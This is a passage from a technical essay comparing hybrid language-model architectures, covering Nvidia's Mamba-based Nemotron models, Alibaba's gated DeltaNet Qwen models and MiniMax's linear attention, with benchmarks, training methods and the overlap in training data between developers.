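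### Nemotron-H and its transformer twin

Nvidia released Nemotron-H in April 2025 in two main sizes, 8 billion and 56 billion parameters. It trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 20 trillion, using 6,144 of its H100 processors for the larger one. Attention layers make up about 8% of the total (4 of 52 in the smaller model and 10 of 118 in the larger), the share that Waleffe and colleagues' experiments had favoured. The rest are split equally between Mamba-2 layers and networks that process each token separately. The ratio of Mamba-2 to attention layers is therefore 6:1 in the smaller model and 5.4:1 in the larger, which is slightly more attention than Jamba's 7:1.

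To isolate the effect of the design, Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter transformer, Nemotron-T, on the same data. The transformer has 32 attention layers and the hybrid has four, so the hybrid's KV cache is an eighth of the size. Across the 15 tests in Nvidia's results table, the hybrid averages 64.0 and the transformer 63.7. The table shows the hybrid ahead on eight tests, although Nvidia counts seven. The transformer leads on all four tests of mathematics and science, by up to 2.9 points, and the hybrid leads on all five tests of common sense, by up to 2.4. This pattern could reflect a real difference in what the two designs learn, but it could also be chance, since each model was trained only once.

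Comparisons with other developers' transformers are weaker evidence about architecture, because the training data also differ. The 56-billion-parameter hybrid beat Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on 16 of 17 tests. It performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Among the three models, the hybrid scored highest on nine tests and Qwen on seven.

Nvidia measured speed on H100 processors with prompts of 65,536 tokens and answers of 1,024, processing as many requests at once as it could. Per processor, the 56-billion-parameter model produced 2.4 times as many tokens per second as either of those larger transformers. The 8-billion-parameter model was 3 times as fast as Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.8 times as fast as Qwen-2.5-7B. Those two transformers are close in size, so much of the gap between the two ratios must come from choices unrelated to Mamba. The long prompts also favoured the hybrids, but Nvidia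 ran them on an early version of their software, while engineers had spent years tuning the software for transformers.

### Making the larger model smaller

Nvidia wanted the larger model to run on a single consumer graphics card with 32 GiB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take 29.5 GiB and leave almost no room for long texts. Nvidia therefore pruned the model, removing parts of it to reach 47 billion parameters, and then used distillation to train what was left to imitate the original.

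To decide what to prune, the researchers removed one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the numbers that the model passes to its output stage. They scored the units inside the token-by-token networks by how strongly they responded to sample text. They listed about 400 combinations of layers and network widths that would fit in memory with a million-token text. They ranked these candidates by how often each predicted the next token correctly and how often it agreed with the original model's prediction. They tested the top 130 on benchmarks and kept three.

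Nvidia then trained each of the three candidates on about 7 billion tokens, with the original model as teacher. Pruning had cut one candidate's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 91.4 to 19.5, and this short distillation brought it back to 90.5. Nvidia trained its preferred candidate on another 63 billion tokens, about 1/300 of what pretraining from scratch would have taken. The finished model keeps 5 of the 10 attention layers and 44 of the 54 Mamba-2 layers. It runs 20% faster than the original and scores almost as well.

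The 47-billion-parameter model adds almost nothing to a diversity hedge, for the same reasons that a converted transformer doesn't. Nvidia also selected it partly for its agreement with the original model, a criterion that favors candidates that repeat the original's mistakes.

Nvidia used a similar method for its next hybrid, Nemotron Nano 2, in August 2025. The company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens and compressed it to 9 billion parameters so that it could handle 128,000 tokens on one processor with 22 GiB of memory (Nvidia, 2025). The compressed model ran up to six times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 16,000, with similar or better accuracy on reasoning tests.

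### Nemotron 3

The next generation replaced the ordinary feed-forward networks with mixtures of experts. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 23 Mamba-2, 23 mixture-of-experts and 6 attention layers, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 40 Mamba-2, 40 mixture-of-experts and 8 attention layers.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a model with 108 layers, of which 48 are mixtures of experts. The memory figures imply that the other 60 are 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. Each Mamba-2 layer has a state of 256 × 64 × 128 numbers, which takes 8 MiB in 32-bit form. An attention layer with 2 key-value heads of size 128 stores 512 bytes per token in 8-bit form, or 32 MiB for 65,536 tokens. Nvidia reports that the KV cache becomes larger than the Mamba states at about that length, so there must be four Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer.

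| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Mamba-2 layers | Attention layers | Layer ratio | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, smaller | 8 billion (all) | 24 | 4 | 6:1 | 15 trillion |
| Nemotron-H, larger | 56 billion (all) | 54 | 10 | 5.4:1 | 20 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion) | 23 | 6 | 3.8:1 | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion (12.7 billion) | 40 | 8 | 5:1 | 25 trillion |
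| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 48 | 12 | 4:1 | 20 trillion |

Nvidia has not moved towards a pure Mamba model. If anything, the Nemotron 3 models have a higher proportion of attention layers than Nemotron-H, perhaps because Nvidia also cut the key-value heads in each attention layer from 8 to 2, which reduced the memory each layer needs.

Nano matched or beat two transformers of similar size, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On a single H200 processor, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 16,000, it was 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3 and 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS.

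GPT-OSS-120B is the fairest comparison for Super. Super produced up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 64,000-token answers. It scored much higher on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs (60.5 to 41.9), and lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (81.2 to 88.0). The two were within three points of each other on general knowledge and science. Nvidia also reports that Super was 7.5 times as fast as Qwen3.5-122B, but this is weak evidence about Mamba because Qwen3.5 is itself a hybrid, and Nvidia ran it with 16-bit numbers while GPT-OSS had 4-bit weights.

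Ultra's relative speed depends heavily on the task, and Mamba's advantage shows mainly when a model writes long answers. With 8,000-token prompts and 64,000-token answers, Ultra was 5.9 times as fast as Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, neither of which has recurrent layers. It was also 1.6 times as fast as the largest Qwen3.5. But with 50,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, it was slower than Qwen3.5. The computation needed to read a prompt is roughly proportional to a model's active parameters, and Ultra has 55 billion to Qwen3.5's 17 billion.

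Ultra scored lowest of the seven models in Nvidia's comparison on SWE-Bench Verified (70.7, against 75.7 for Kimi-K2.6) but had the lowest rate of made-up answers on a test of factual knowledge. DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* calls it far faster than its competitors but not in the top tier for performance. Nvidia reports no matching transformer for Super or Ultra, so the pair of 8-billion-parameter models from 2025 remains its best evidence about the effect of the architecture alone.

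### Text and answers from other developers' models

Nvidia draws much of its pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also uses language models to rewrite pages and produce new material. For Nemotron-H, it assembled 6.3 trillion tokens of English web text, including about 1.9 trillion that a Mistral AI model had rewritten. For Nemotron 3, it used Alibaba's Qwen3 for most of this work. One version produced 2.1 trillion tokens by rewriting web pages of good but not top quality, and also translated pages from nine languages into English. Another rewrote all the Python code in the collection. Super and Ultra use adapted versions of Nano's data, so all three models were trained on text written by Qwen3.

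Nvidia is unusually open about which models it used. The main ones come from eight outside developers:

| Developer | Models | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5, Qwen3 (several sizes), Qwen3-Coder-480B | Rewritten and translated web text, code, science questions with reasoning, software repairs |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3, V3.2, V3.2-Speciale, V4-Pro | Solutions in mathematics, science and programming; use of a computer's command line |
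| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B | Python problems and solutions, competition programming, financial questions |
| Mistral AI | Mistral NeMo 12B, Mixtral 8x22B | Rewritten web text and programming problems for Nemotron-H |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Cleaned-up web pages containing code |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | New answers for Super's post-training |
| MiniMax | M2, M2.1, M2.5 | Web searches and software repairs |
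| Z.ai | GLM-4.7, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | Tool use, conversation and web searches |

All of these models use attention rather than recurrent layers to move information between tokens. The list is also incomplete, because Nvidia trained Ultra for office work on full solutions from a model it identifies only as "a strong model". Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, an auditor that might be related to that model could not count as independent of Ultra.

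A model that rewrites a web page mostly passes on what the page said, though it can add errors or leave things out. A model that solves problems passes on much more of its own behaviour, because the student model trained on its solutions learns its reasoning as well as its answers. Nvidia filters these solutions by running code, comparing results with known answers or asking another model to judge them. These checks catch many mistakes, but some miss errors the teacher makes consistently. For one set of 3.5 million multiple-choice questions in Super's pretraining, Nvidia had DeepSeek-V3 answer each question several times and kept only the solutions that agreed with the majority. This removes random errors but keeps a wrong answer that the teacher gives nearly every time.

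It is hard to measure how much a student model picks up from such data, and Nvidia's tests of its synthetic data measure accuracy rather than shared mistakes. They do show that small amounts can matter. When Nvidia trained a partly trained Nano on a further 100 billion tokens that included a set of synthetic legal texts, the model's average on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Qwen3-235B had written or checked many of those texts. A teacher that can raise a student's score by ten points this way can presumably also pass on some of its misconceptions.

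### Post-training with the usual methods

Super and Ultra began post-training by imitating example answers, most of them from the models in the table. Super used more than 7 million examples. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for results that a program could verify on tasks such as mathematics problems and software repairs. Nvidia used a version of GRPO, a method DeepSeek had introduced for transformers, which compares several attempts at the same task.

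A separate reward model scored answers for qualities that a program cannot verify, such as helpfulness. Nvidia built the reward models for both Nano and Super by further training Qwen3-235B, a transformer from Alibaba, on human judgements. Qwen3 therefore influenced which behaviour training reinforced in the hybrids, although they don't contain its weights. If Qwen3 was biased towards confident or wordy answers, some of that bias might have remained after the further training. Nvidia built Ultra's reward model from Ultra itself.

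Ultra also learned from more than ten specialised teachers, for areas such as programming, web search and resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. All of them grew out of versions of Ultra. The student writes an answer, and a teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

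If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the signal is +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to produce that token. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39. The student gets a signal at every token, which is far more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

One of these teachers, used for general reasoning, was a version of Ultra that Nvidia trained on 40 billion tokens, more than 90% of them produced by DeepSeek's V4 models. The teacher reached DeepSeek's level on several tests, but passed only part of its advantage on to the student. The student closed 51% of the gap to its teacher on a set of olympiad mathematics questions, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Nvidia suspects that the training signal is weak when the student rarely produces the teacher's kind of reasoning.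 On agent tasks such as repairing software, where the student already tried similar steps, it usually closed more than 80% of the gap.

Nvidia did not need a separate way of training Mamba models for any of this. In 2025, it put another matched pair, an experimental hybrid and an experimental transformer, through the same types of post-training and got nearly identical results. The hybrid scored 67.4 to the transformer's 68.0 on general knowledge, 68.5 to 68.8 on mathematics, and 65.4 to 64.3 on calling software tools. This suggests that Nvidia can reuse its pipeline for hybrids, though the pipeline's flaws could carry over just as easily.

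### Number formats and a failure specific to Mamba

Training at this scale depends on storing most numbers in few bits. Nvidia trained the larger Nemotron-H mostly with 8-bit numbers. For Super and Ultra, it stored most numbers in its own NVFP4 format, which uses 4 bits per number plus a shared scale for each block of 16. Nvidia's newest processors, called Blackwell, can calculate directly in this format. Nvidia kept attention layers and some other parts at higher precision, including the last step of each Mamba-2 layer, where 4-bit rounding had turned too many small values into zero.

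Ultra's training broke down twice. Nvidia traced the first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a cut in numerical precision near the output stage, unrelated to Mamba. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens, so it went back to an earlier point, began lowering the size of the training steps sooner and ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

Running Super exposed a problem that does come from the recurrent state. In a KV cache, a rounding error in one token's entry stays in that entry. A Mamba-2 layer rewrites its whole state at every token, so it rounds numbers that already contain earlier rounding errors. Suppose the layer keeps 99% of its state at each step and each rounding adds an error of size e in the same direction. The total error then approaches

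e × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = e ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100e

When Nvidia stored the states of an early version of Super in 16 bits instead of 32, accuracy on a programming test barely changed, but the average answer grew from about 21,800 tokens to 29,800. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that each answer now took over a third more computation to produce.

Nvidia fixed this with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average. A value of 0.3, for example, would become 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The errors then partly cancel. If each error has a typical size of e, their typical total in the example above falls from 100e to about 7e. Answers returned to their normal length. Nvidia's Blackwell processors have a dedicated instruction for stochastic rounding.

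### Serving software

Nvidia serves its hybrids with vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and with its own TensorRT-LLM. Both also serve transformers, and engineers designed many of their features around the transformer's KV cache. In one common technique, a small part of the model drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all at once. If a draft token is wrong, a transformer deletes that token's entry from the cache. A Mamba-2 layer has already overwritten its state, so Nvidia saves a copy of the state at every draft step and restores the one saved after the last correct token.

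Saved copies of the Mamba state also help when many requests begin with the same text. A transformer can reuse its cache for the shared part, but a recurrent layer can avoid reprocessing that part only if its state was saved at the right point. Nvidia also changed vLLM so that one group of processors can handle the prompt and pass the cache and Mamba states to another group, which generates the answer.

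Nvidia contributed that last change and several others to vLLM, which makes it easier for any developer to run a Mamba hybrid. AI21 would have struggled to pay for all this engineering alone. But a serious bug in vLLM could now affect both hybrids and transformers.

### What remained of Mamba's separateness

Nemotron-T is roughly the model Nvidia would have built without Mamba. It shares its developer, data and post-training methods with the hybrid, so any independence between the two comes from their sequence layers and the random differences between training runs. A Nemotron model has more reasons to be independent of a Qwen or DeepSeek transformer, because another company built it and pretrained it from its own starting weights, but it has also learned from text and answers that Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote. A company that used Nemotron to check Qwen3's work would be relying on a model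 trained partly on Qwen3's output, which might miss some of the same mistakes.

Two models with similar scores may fail on the same questions or on different ones. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid and its transformer counterpart each fail on about 36% of questions, so both would fail on about 13% of questions if their errors were independent and 36% if their errors were identical. The Nemotron-H report gives only each model's scores, and Nvidia's list of released models includes the hybrid but not the transformer, so outside researchers cannot easily measure the overlap.

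Nvidia has released weights, training recipes and much of its data, so a funder could pay a team to train a Mamba hybrid on text that no other language model has written or altered, with far less engineering than in 2023. But most teams will probably find it easier to download Nvidia's data as well, and any model they train on it, whatever its architecture, will learn from the same Qwen3 rewrites.

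## Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8: gated DeltaNet in Alibaba's main models

Alibaba has also turned to hybrids, but its recurrent layer, gated DeltaNet, differs from Nemotron 3's. The company first used the layer in September 2025 in Qwen3-Next, an experimental model with 80 billion parameters. By August 2026, gated DeltaNet made up three-quarters of the sequence layers in Alibaba's flagship model, which had 2.4 trillion parameters.

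### Correcting the table instead of adding to it

Plain linear attention can only add to its table. Suppose a layer stores the value 2 under a key of length 1, and a later token stores 5 under the same key because the fact has changed. A query with that key then returns 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 5.

Under the delta rule, the layer first looks up what the table already returns for the key, then adds only the difference:

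Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value the table currently returns, so the bracketed term is the error. The layer uses the current token to compute βₜ, the fraction of the error to correct, which is between 0 and 1. In the example, the table returns 2 and the error is 3, so the new result is 2 + 3 = 5 if βₜ = 1 and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 if βₜ = 0.5.

The rule also reduces interference between keys that overlap without being identical. In the earlier example, a table held 5 under (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and storing 10 under (0.6, 0.8) made the query for (1, 0) return 11. With the delta rule at full strength, the layer first computes what the table already returns for the new key, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, and adds only the missing 1.4. The new key then returns exactly 10, and (1, 0) returns 5.84, which is much closer to the correct 5. The table is still the same size, so the limit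 on copying arbitrary text remains.

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) recounts. They used it to adjust a network's weights during training. DeltaNet layers use it to update the recurrent state as the model processes its input.

### Adding the decay gate

DeltaNet replaces an old item only when a similar key comes along. If a text moves on to a new subject, the old material stays in the table and gets in the way. Mamba-2 has the opposite problem, because its decay shrinks everything in a head's state equally, including items the model still needs. Gated DeltaNet combines the two mechanisms:

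Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The decay gate αₜ is another number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. Suppose the table holds 2 under one key and 4 under a second key at right angles to it. The layer now stores 5 under the first key, with α = 0.9 and β = 1. The decay shrinks the stored values to 1.8 and 3.6. The correction then adds 3.2 to the first, which brings it to 5, and leaves the second at 3.6. An α close to 0 would have nearly erased the second value. If α is always 1, the formula is the ordinary delta rule. Without the subtraction inside the bracket, the formula has the same form as Mamba-2's update. Moonshot AI later refined the decay gate for its Kimi models.

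Both gates depend only on the current token's vector in the current layer. Yarden and colleagues traced Mamba-2's trouble with phonebooks to this feature. They did not test gated DeltaNet, but it may have the same weakness.

### From university papers to Alibaba

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA in Lugano, proposed the delta rule for linear attention in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). They wanted to get round the limited capacity of a table that can only be added to, and tested the idea on artificial retrieval tasks, translation and language modelling.

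Models using the delta rule were hard to train at scale. Each update multiplies the state by a matrix, I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, so combining two updates means multiplying two matrices. Mamba's updates multiply the state by plain numbers, which take less computation to combine. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues at MIT, Soochow University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab found a compact way to write the combined effect of the delta-rule updates for a block of tokens, which let graphics processors handle the tokens in each block in parallel.

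Yang then worked with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia to add the decay gate. Their paper, *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), reports that the resulting layer outperformed both Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, and that adding some attention improved results further. Nvidia helped develop the layer that Alibaba adopted, but kept Mamba-2 in its own Nemotron 3 models.

Alibaba could use the idea without hiring anyone or buying a company. Academic researchers had also released working code in an open-source library, Flash Linear Attention. When the developers of the serving program vLLM added support for Qwen3-Next, they thanked that library's team, including Yu Zhang, for reviewing the gated DeltaNet code (vLLM, 2025). Zhang had also helped evaluate the models in *Gated Delta Networks*. Alibaba has since written its own version of the code, FlashQLA, which runs the layer two to three times as fast as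 the library's code does when a model reads text.

### Qwen3-Next

Qwen3-Next has 48 sequence layers: 36 gated DeltaNet layers and 12 "gated attention" layers, which use full attention with an extra gate on the output. They are arranged in 12 identical groups, each with three DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A mixture of experts follows every sequence layer, and only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters are active for each token.

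Going by the sizes in Qwen's model card, each gated DeltaNet layer keeps 32 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, which take 1 MiB in 16-bit form, so all 36 layers need 36 MiB. The 12 attention layers store 24 KiB per token, or 6 GiB for a text of 262,144 tokens. If all 48 layers used this kind of attention, they would need 24 GiB for the same text, so gated DeltaNet saves about 18 GiB.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* explains that the company chose gated DeltaNet because, in its experiments, the layer was better than Mamba-2 at learning from examples in the prompt. It also found that a 3:1 mixture of gated DeltaNet and attention layers consistently beat models with only one kind of sequence layer. Alibaba did not publish the scores behind either finding at the time.

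Its main claim about cost was that Qwen3-Next needed only 9.3% of the computation used to train Qwen3-32B, and performed better. But Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Qwen3-Next. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, which gives

(3 × 15) ÷ (32 × 36) ≈ 4%

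The mixture of experts and the shorter training run are therefore more than enough to explain the saving, even without gated DeltaNet.

Alibaba's other baseline, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a transformer that also has about 3 billion active parameters. Qwen3-Next took "less than 80%" of the processor hours used to train that model, but it trained on only 42% as many tokens. If the figure was close to 80%, each token took nearly twice as much processor time. More experts and less mature software could explain this, but the comparison isn't evidence that the new layer reduced the processor time needed for training.

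The speed figures are more informative because they change with text length. Qwen3-Next read prompts of 4,000 tokens nearly 7 times as fast as Qwen3-32B, and prompts of more than 32,000 tokens over 10 times as fast. Its advantage in generating text grew from nearly 4 times to over 10 times. Much of the advantage on short texts must come from having about a tenth as many active parameters. The advantage grew with length, as expected from replacing most of the attention layers.

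Qwen3-Next also did well on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, it scored 93.5 at 256,000 tokens, compared with 82.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 91.0 for a Qwen3 transformer with 235 billion parameters. At a million tokens, however, the larger transformer scored 84.5 and Qwen3-Next scored 80.3. Each score is based on 260 questions, and the transformers used a different technique from Qwen3-Next to extend the length of text they could process.

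Qwen3-Next did much worse than the 235-billion-parameter model in simulated customer service, where a model has to use software tools. It scored 57.3 to the larger model's 74.6 on retail tasks, and 13.2 to 32.5 on telecoms tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no recurrent layers but a similar number of active parameters, scored 57.0 and 12.3. The weakness therefore probably has more to do with the number of active parameters than with the recurrent layers.

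### Into the main product line

Qwen3-Next was a side project. Alibaba's flagship at the time, Qwen3-Max, had over a trillion parameters and kept the ordinary Qwen3 design, according to The Decoder. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running language models cheaply, found that Qwen3-Next was uncompetitive in practice and, contrary to Alibaba's claim, weaker than Qwen3-32B. It was unclear whether gated DeltaNet would keep improving with more parameters and data.

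Alibaba had already said it would develop the design into Qwen3.5, which it released in early 2026. The 397-billion-parameter version repeats the same group of four layers 15 times. The Kaitchup took the model's results as clear evidence that gated DeltaNet scales. The results are convincing as engineering, but they don't show how much the layer contributed, because Alibaba changed other things too. Qwen3.5 was trained on images and text together from the start, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports that it covers 201 languages, up from 119.

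Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August as its largest model so far, built on Qwen3.5's foundation. It then published the weights, which it had not done before for a model in its top "Max" range.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active per token) | Gated DeltaNet layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 36 | 12 full |
| Qwen3.5 | Early 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | 45 | 15 full |
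| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 69 | 23 full |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion (6 billion) | 36 | 12 sparse |

The layer ratio has stayed at 3:1 throughout. The one gap in the record is Qwen3.7-Max, whose architecture Alibaba did not disclose, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

Qwen3.8-Max was close to the best American models of the time on some tasks. In the comparison on Qwen's model card, it scored 86.6 on Terminal Bench, a test of completing tasks on a computer's command line, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (84.6) and behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (88.8). On a harder version of the software-repair test SWE-bench, it scored 67.7, well behind Fable 5's 80.0.

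### A matched test of the layer

Alibaba published its best evidence about gated DeltaNet itself almost a year after Qwen3-Next, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three models, each with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters (3 billion active) and each trained on 480 billion tokens. One uses full attention in every layer. The other two use it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of them uses gated DeltaNet and the other uses sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent tokens (here, 128).

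| Design | MATH | EvalPlus (Python) | MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.4 | 51.0 | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 45.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 53.8 |

The gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, all except EvalPlus. Its average lead was nearly four points, far larger than the 0.3-point gap between Nvidia's matched 8-billion-parameter models. The two experiments used different recurrent layers, but Alibaba's models also trained on only about 3% as many tokens as Nvidia's. Part of the lead could therefore come from faster early learning, an advantage that would fade with more training. The matched Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 allow a closer look at this possibility.

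Qiu and colleagues caution that the results don't show which component causes each improvement. Like Nvidia, they report only scores, not which questions each model got wrong.

AI21 had left explicit position signals out of Jamba without apparent harm. When Alibaba removed them from the attention layers of its own hybrid, the model looked almost the same in ordinary pretraining tests, but after post-training it was much more likely to generate text endlessly, so Alibaba kept the signals.

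### Sparse attention in the remaining layers

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in late August, keeps the 36 gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3-Next's layout but has no full attention. In the post *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, calls the model an early preview of Qwen4 and compares its role to Qwen3-Next's role for Qwen3.5.

Its 12 other layers use Qwen Sparse Attention. A small component called the indexer divides the earlier text into blocks of four tokens and averages their keys, using a separate set of small keys made for this purpose. It then scores each block b against the current token:

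score(b) = Σₕ max(0, qₕ · k̄_b)

Here k̄_b is the block's average key, and the sum runs over the indexer's four heads, each with its own query qₕ. The layer keeps the 512 highest-scoring blocks (2,048 tokens) and adds up to three recent tokens that don't yet fill a block. It applies ordinary softmax attention to those tokens, using their original keys and values. In a million-token text, it attends to about 0.2% of the tokens.

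At that length, Alibaba measured the sparse layer at 7.6 times the speed of full attention when reading a prompt and 4.9 times when generating text. The layer doesn't shrink the KV cache, because it may skip a block for one token and use that block for a later one. The memory saving still comes from the gated DeltaNet layers.

Alibaba trained Flash-Next with full attention for most of its pretraining. The company then trained the indexer on about 2 billion tokens to predict which tokens the full-attention layers attended to, switched to sparse attention, and trained the whole model on another 200 billion tokens. Like a converted transformer, the sparse version is therefore likely to inherit many of the full-attention model's errors.

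The swap caused little loss of accuracy. The sparse model averaged 76.8 on eight general tests, compared with 75.9 for a version that kept full attention. On a test of finding one of eight similar items in a long conversation, the sparse model scored slightly lower at 128,000 tokens (96.0 to 97.1) and higher at a million (26.4 to 20.7), where both did badly. But if the indexer doesn't select a block and the recurrent layers have already lost its details in compression, the sparse model can miss something that full attention would have found.

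Flash-Next has two other new parts. One is a set of lookup tables with 51 billion parameters, which supply extra information about common two- and three-token sequences. The other changes how layers pass on information. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a single running vector that later layers read. Flash-Next has four, with gates that control how much each layer reads from and writes to them.

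Qiu and colleagues traced this flow in a smaller, 20-layer model. One of the four vectors mostly preserved output from the very first layers, and the attention layers drew on it most heavily. They conclude that attention recovers information the recurrent layers would otherwise lose. This fits the evidence from Jamba that attention layers can do much of the retrieval in a hybrid even when they are a minority of its layers.

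Flash-Next roughly matched Alibaba's earlier 397-billion-parameter model with about a ninth of the training computation. It scored higher on eight of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. The comparison is weak evidence about gated DeltaNet, because both models use it. Most of the gain probably came from Flash-Next's new parts, along with a different training algorithm and better-chosen settings.

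### What Alibaba has disclosed about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and disclosed its broad design. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active, plus 328 billion in lookup tables. The sequence layers are gated DeltaNet and Qwen Sparse Attention. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Alibaba's announcement, adds that three gated DeltaNet layers come before each sparse attention layer, so the ratio is still 3:1.

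Alibaba has not published Qwen4-Max's exact formulas, number of training tokens or weights, although 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company plans to release smaller Qwen4 models. Flash-Next is a good guide to how Qwen4-Max probably works, but outside researchers can't inspect Qwen4-Max itself for flaws in its recurrent layers.

### What stayed the same

Alibaba replaced three-quarters of its attention layers but otherwise worked much as before. The clearest example is the training data. Alibaba drew Qwen3-Next's 15 trillion tokens uniformly at random from the 36 trillion it had collected for Qwen3, so an error common in Qwen3's text would be about equally common in Qwen3-Next's. Later models clearly needed new material for images and additional languages, but neither the Qwen3.8 model card nor the paper by Qiu and colleagues identifies the training text.

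The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, appears to have stayed the same since Qwen3.5. Qwen's model cards for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 both list 248,320 token entries, and Flash-Next's lookup tables build on Qwen3.5's vocabulary. Models with the same tokenizer split words in the same places, so they can have the same difficulties with spelling or rare names.

There is less evidence about post-training. Alibaba turned Qwen3-Next into one version that answers directly and another that reasons first, as it had done with its Qwen3 transformers. It reported that reinforcement learning was unstable and slow with the new design at first, but that it solved the problem. SemiAnalysis describes a faster system that Alibaba built for Qwen3.5, which generates practice answers and updates the model at the same time. Alibaba has said much more about this training machinery than about the example answers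 and rewards, which are more likely to determine the models' habits.

The Qwen3-Next model card cites a January 2025 report on an earlier long-text transformer. Six of that report's authors are among the 36 people who wrote the August 2026 paper, including Dayiheng Liu, one of its two corresponding authors. None of the academics who developed the delta-rule layers is among the 36.

Alibaba has published the weights of both Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so researchers can give the two models the same questions and count how often both fail on the same one. The models have similar numbers of active parameters and learned from the same collection of text, but they differ in total size and length of training, so the result wouldn't isolate the effect of gated DeltaNet. It would still show how independent the models' failures are when Alibaba changes most of the sequence layers and keeps the data.

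## MiniMax: linear attention adopted, dropped and replaced

The Chinese company MiniMax based its main model on linear attention before Alibaba built its first hybrid. MiniMax gave up the method within a year of releasing that model, making this the main case in which a developer adopted an alternative to the transformer and then dropped it.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active per token) | Sequence layers |
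|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | 70 Lightning Attention, 10 full attention |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | As in Text-01 |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion (9.8 billion) | 62 full attention |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | About 428 billion (23 billion) | MiniMax Sparse Attention |

### A method in search of a company

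Zhong Yiran had worked on linear attention since 2021. According to *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), an article for the technology site Leiphone, he thought by late 2023 that he had largely solved its problems of quality and speed. He didn't yet know whether it would still work in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and no research group could afford to find out. Zhong approached several companies, and MiniMax agreed to try it after he spoke with its founder, Yan Junjie.

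Zhong later recalled putting the chance of success at close to 99%, and guessed that Yan had thought it was closer to 50%. The project would use more than 80% of MiniMax's research and development resources. Zhong led it and became a senior research director.

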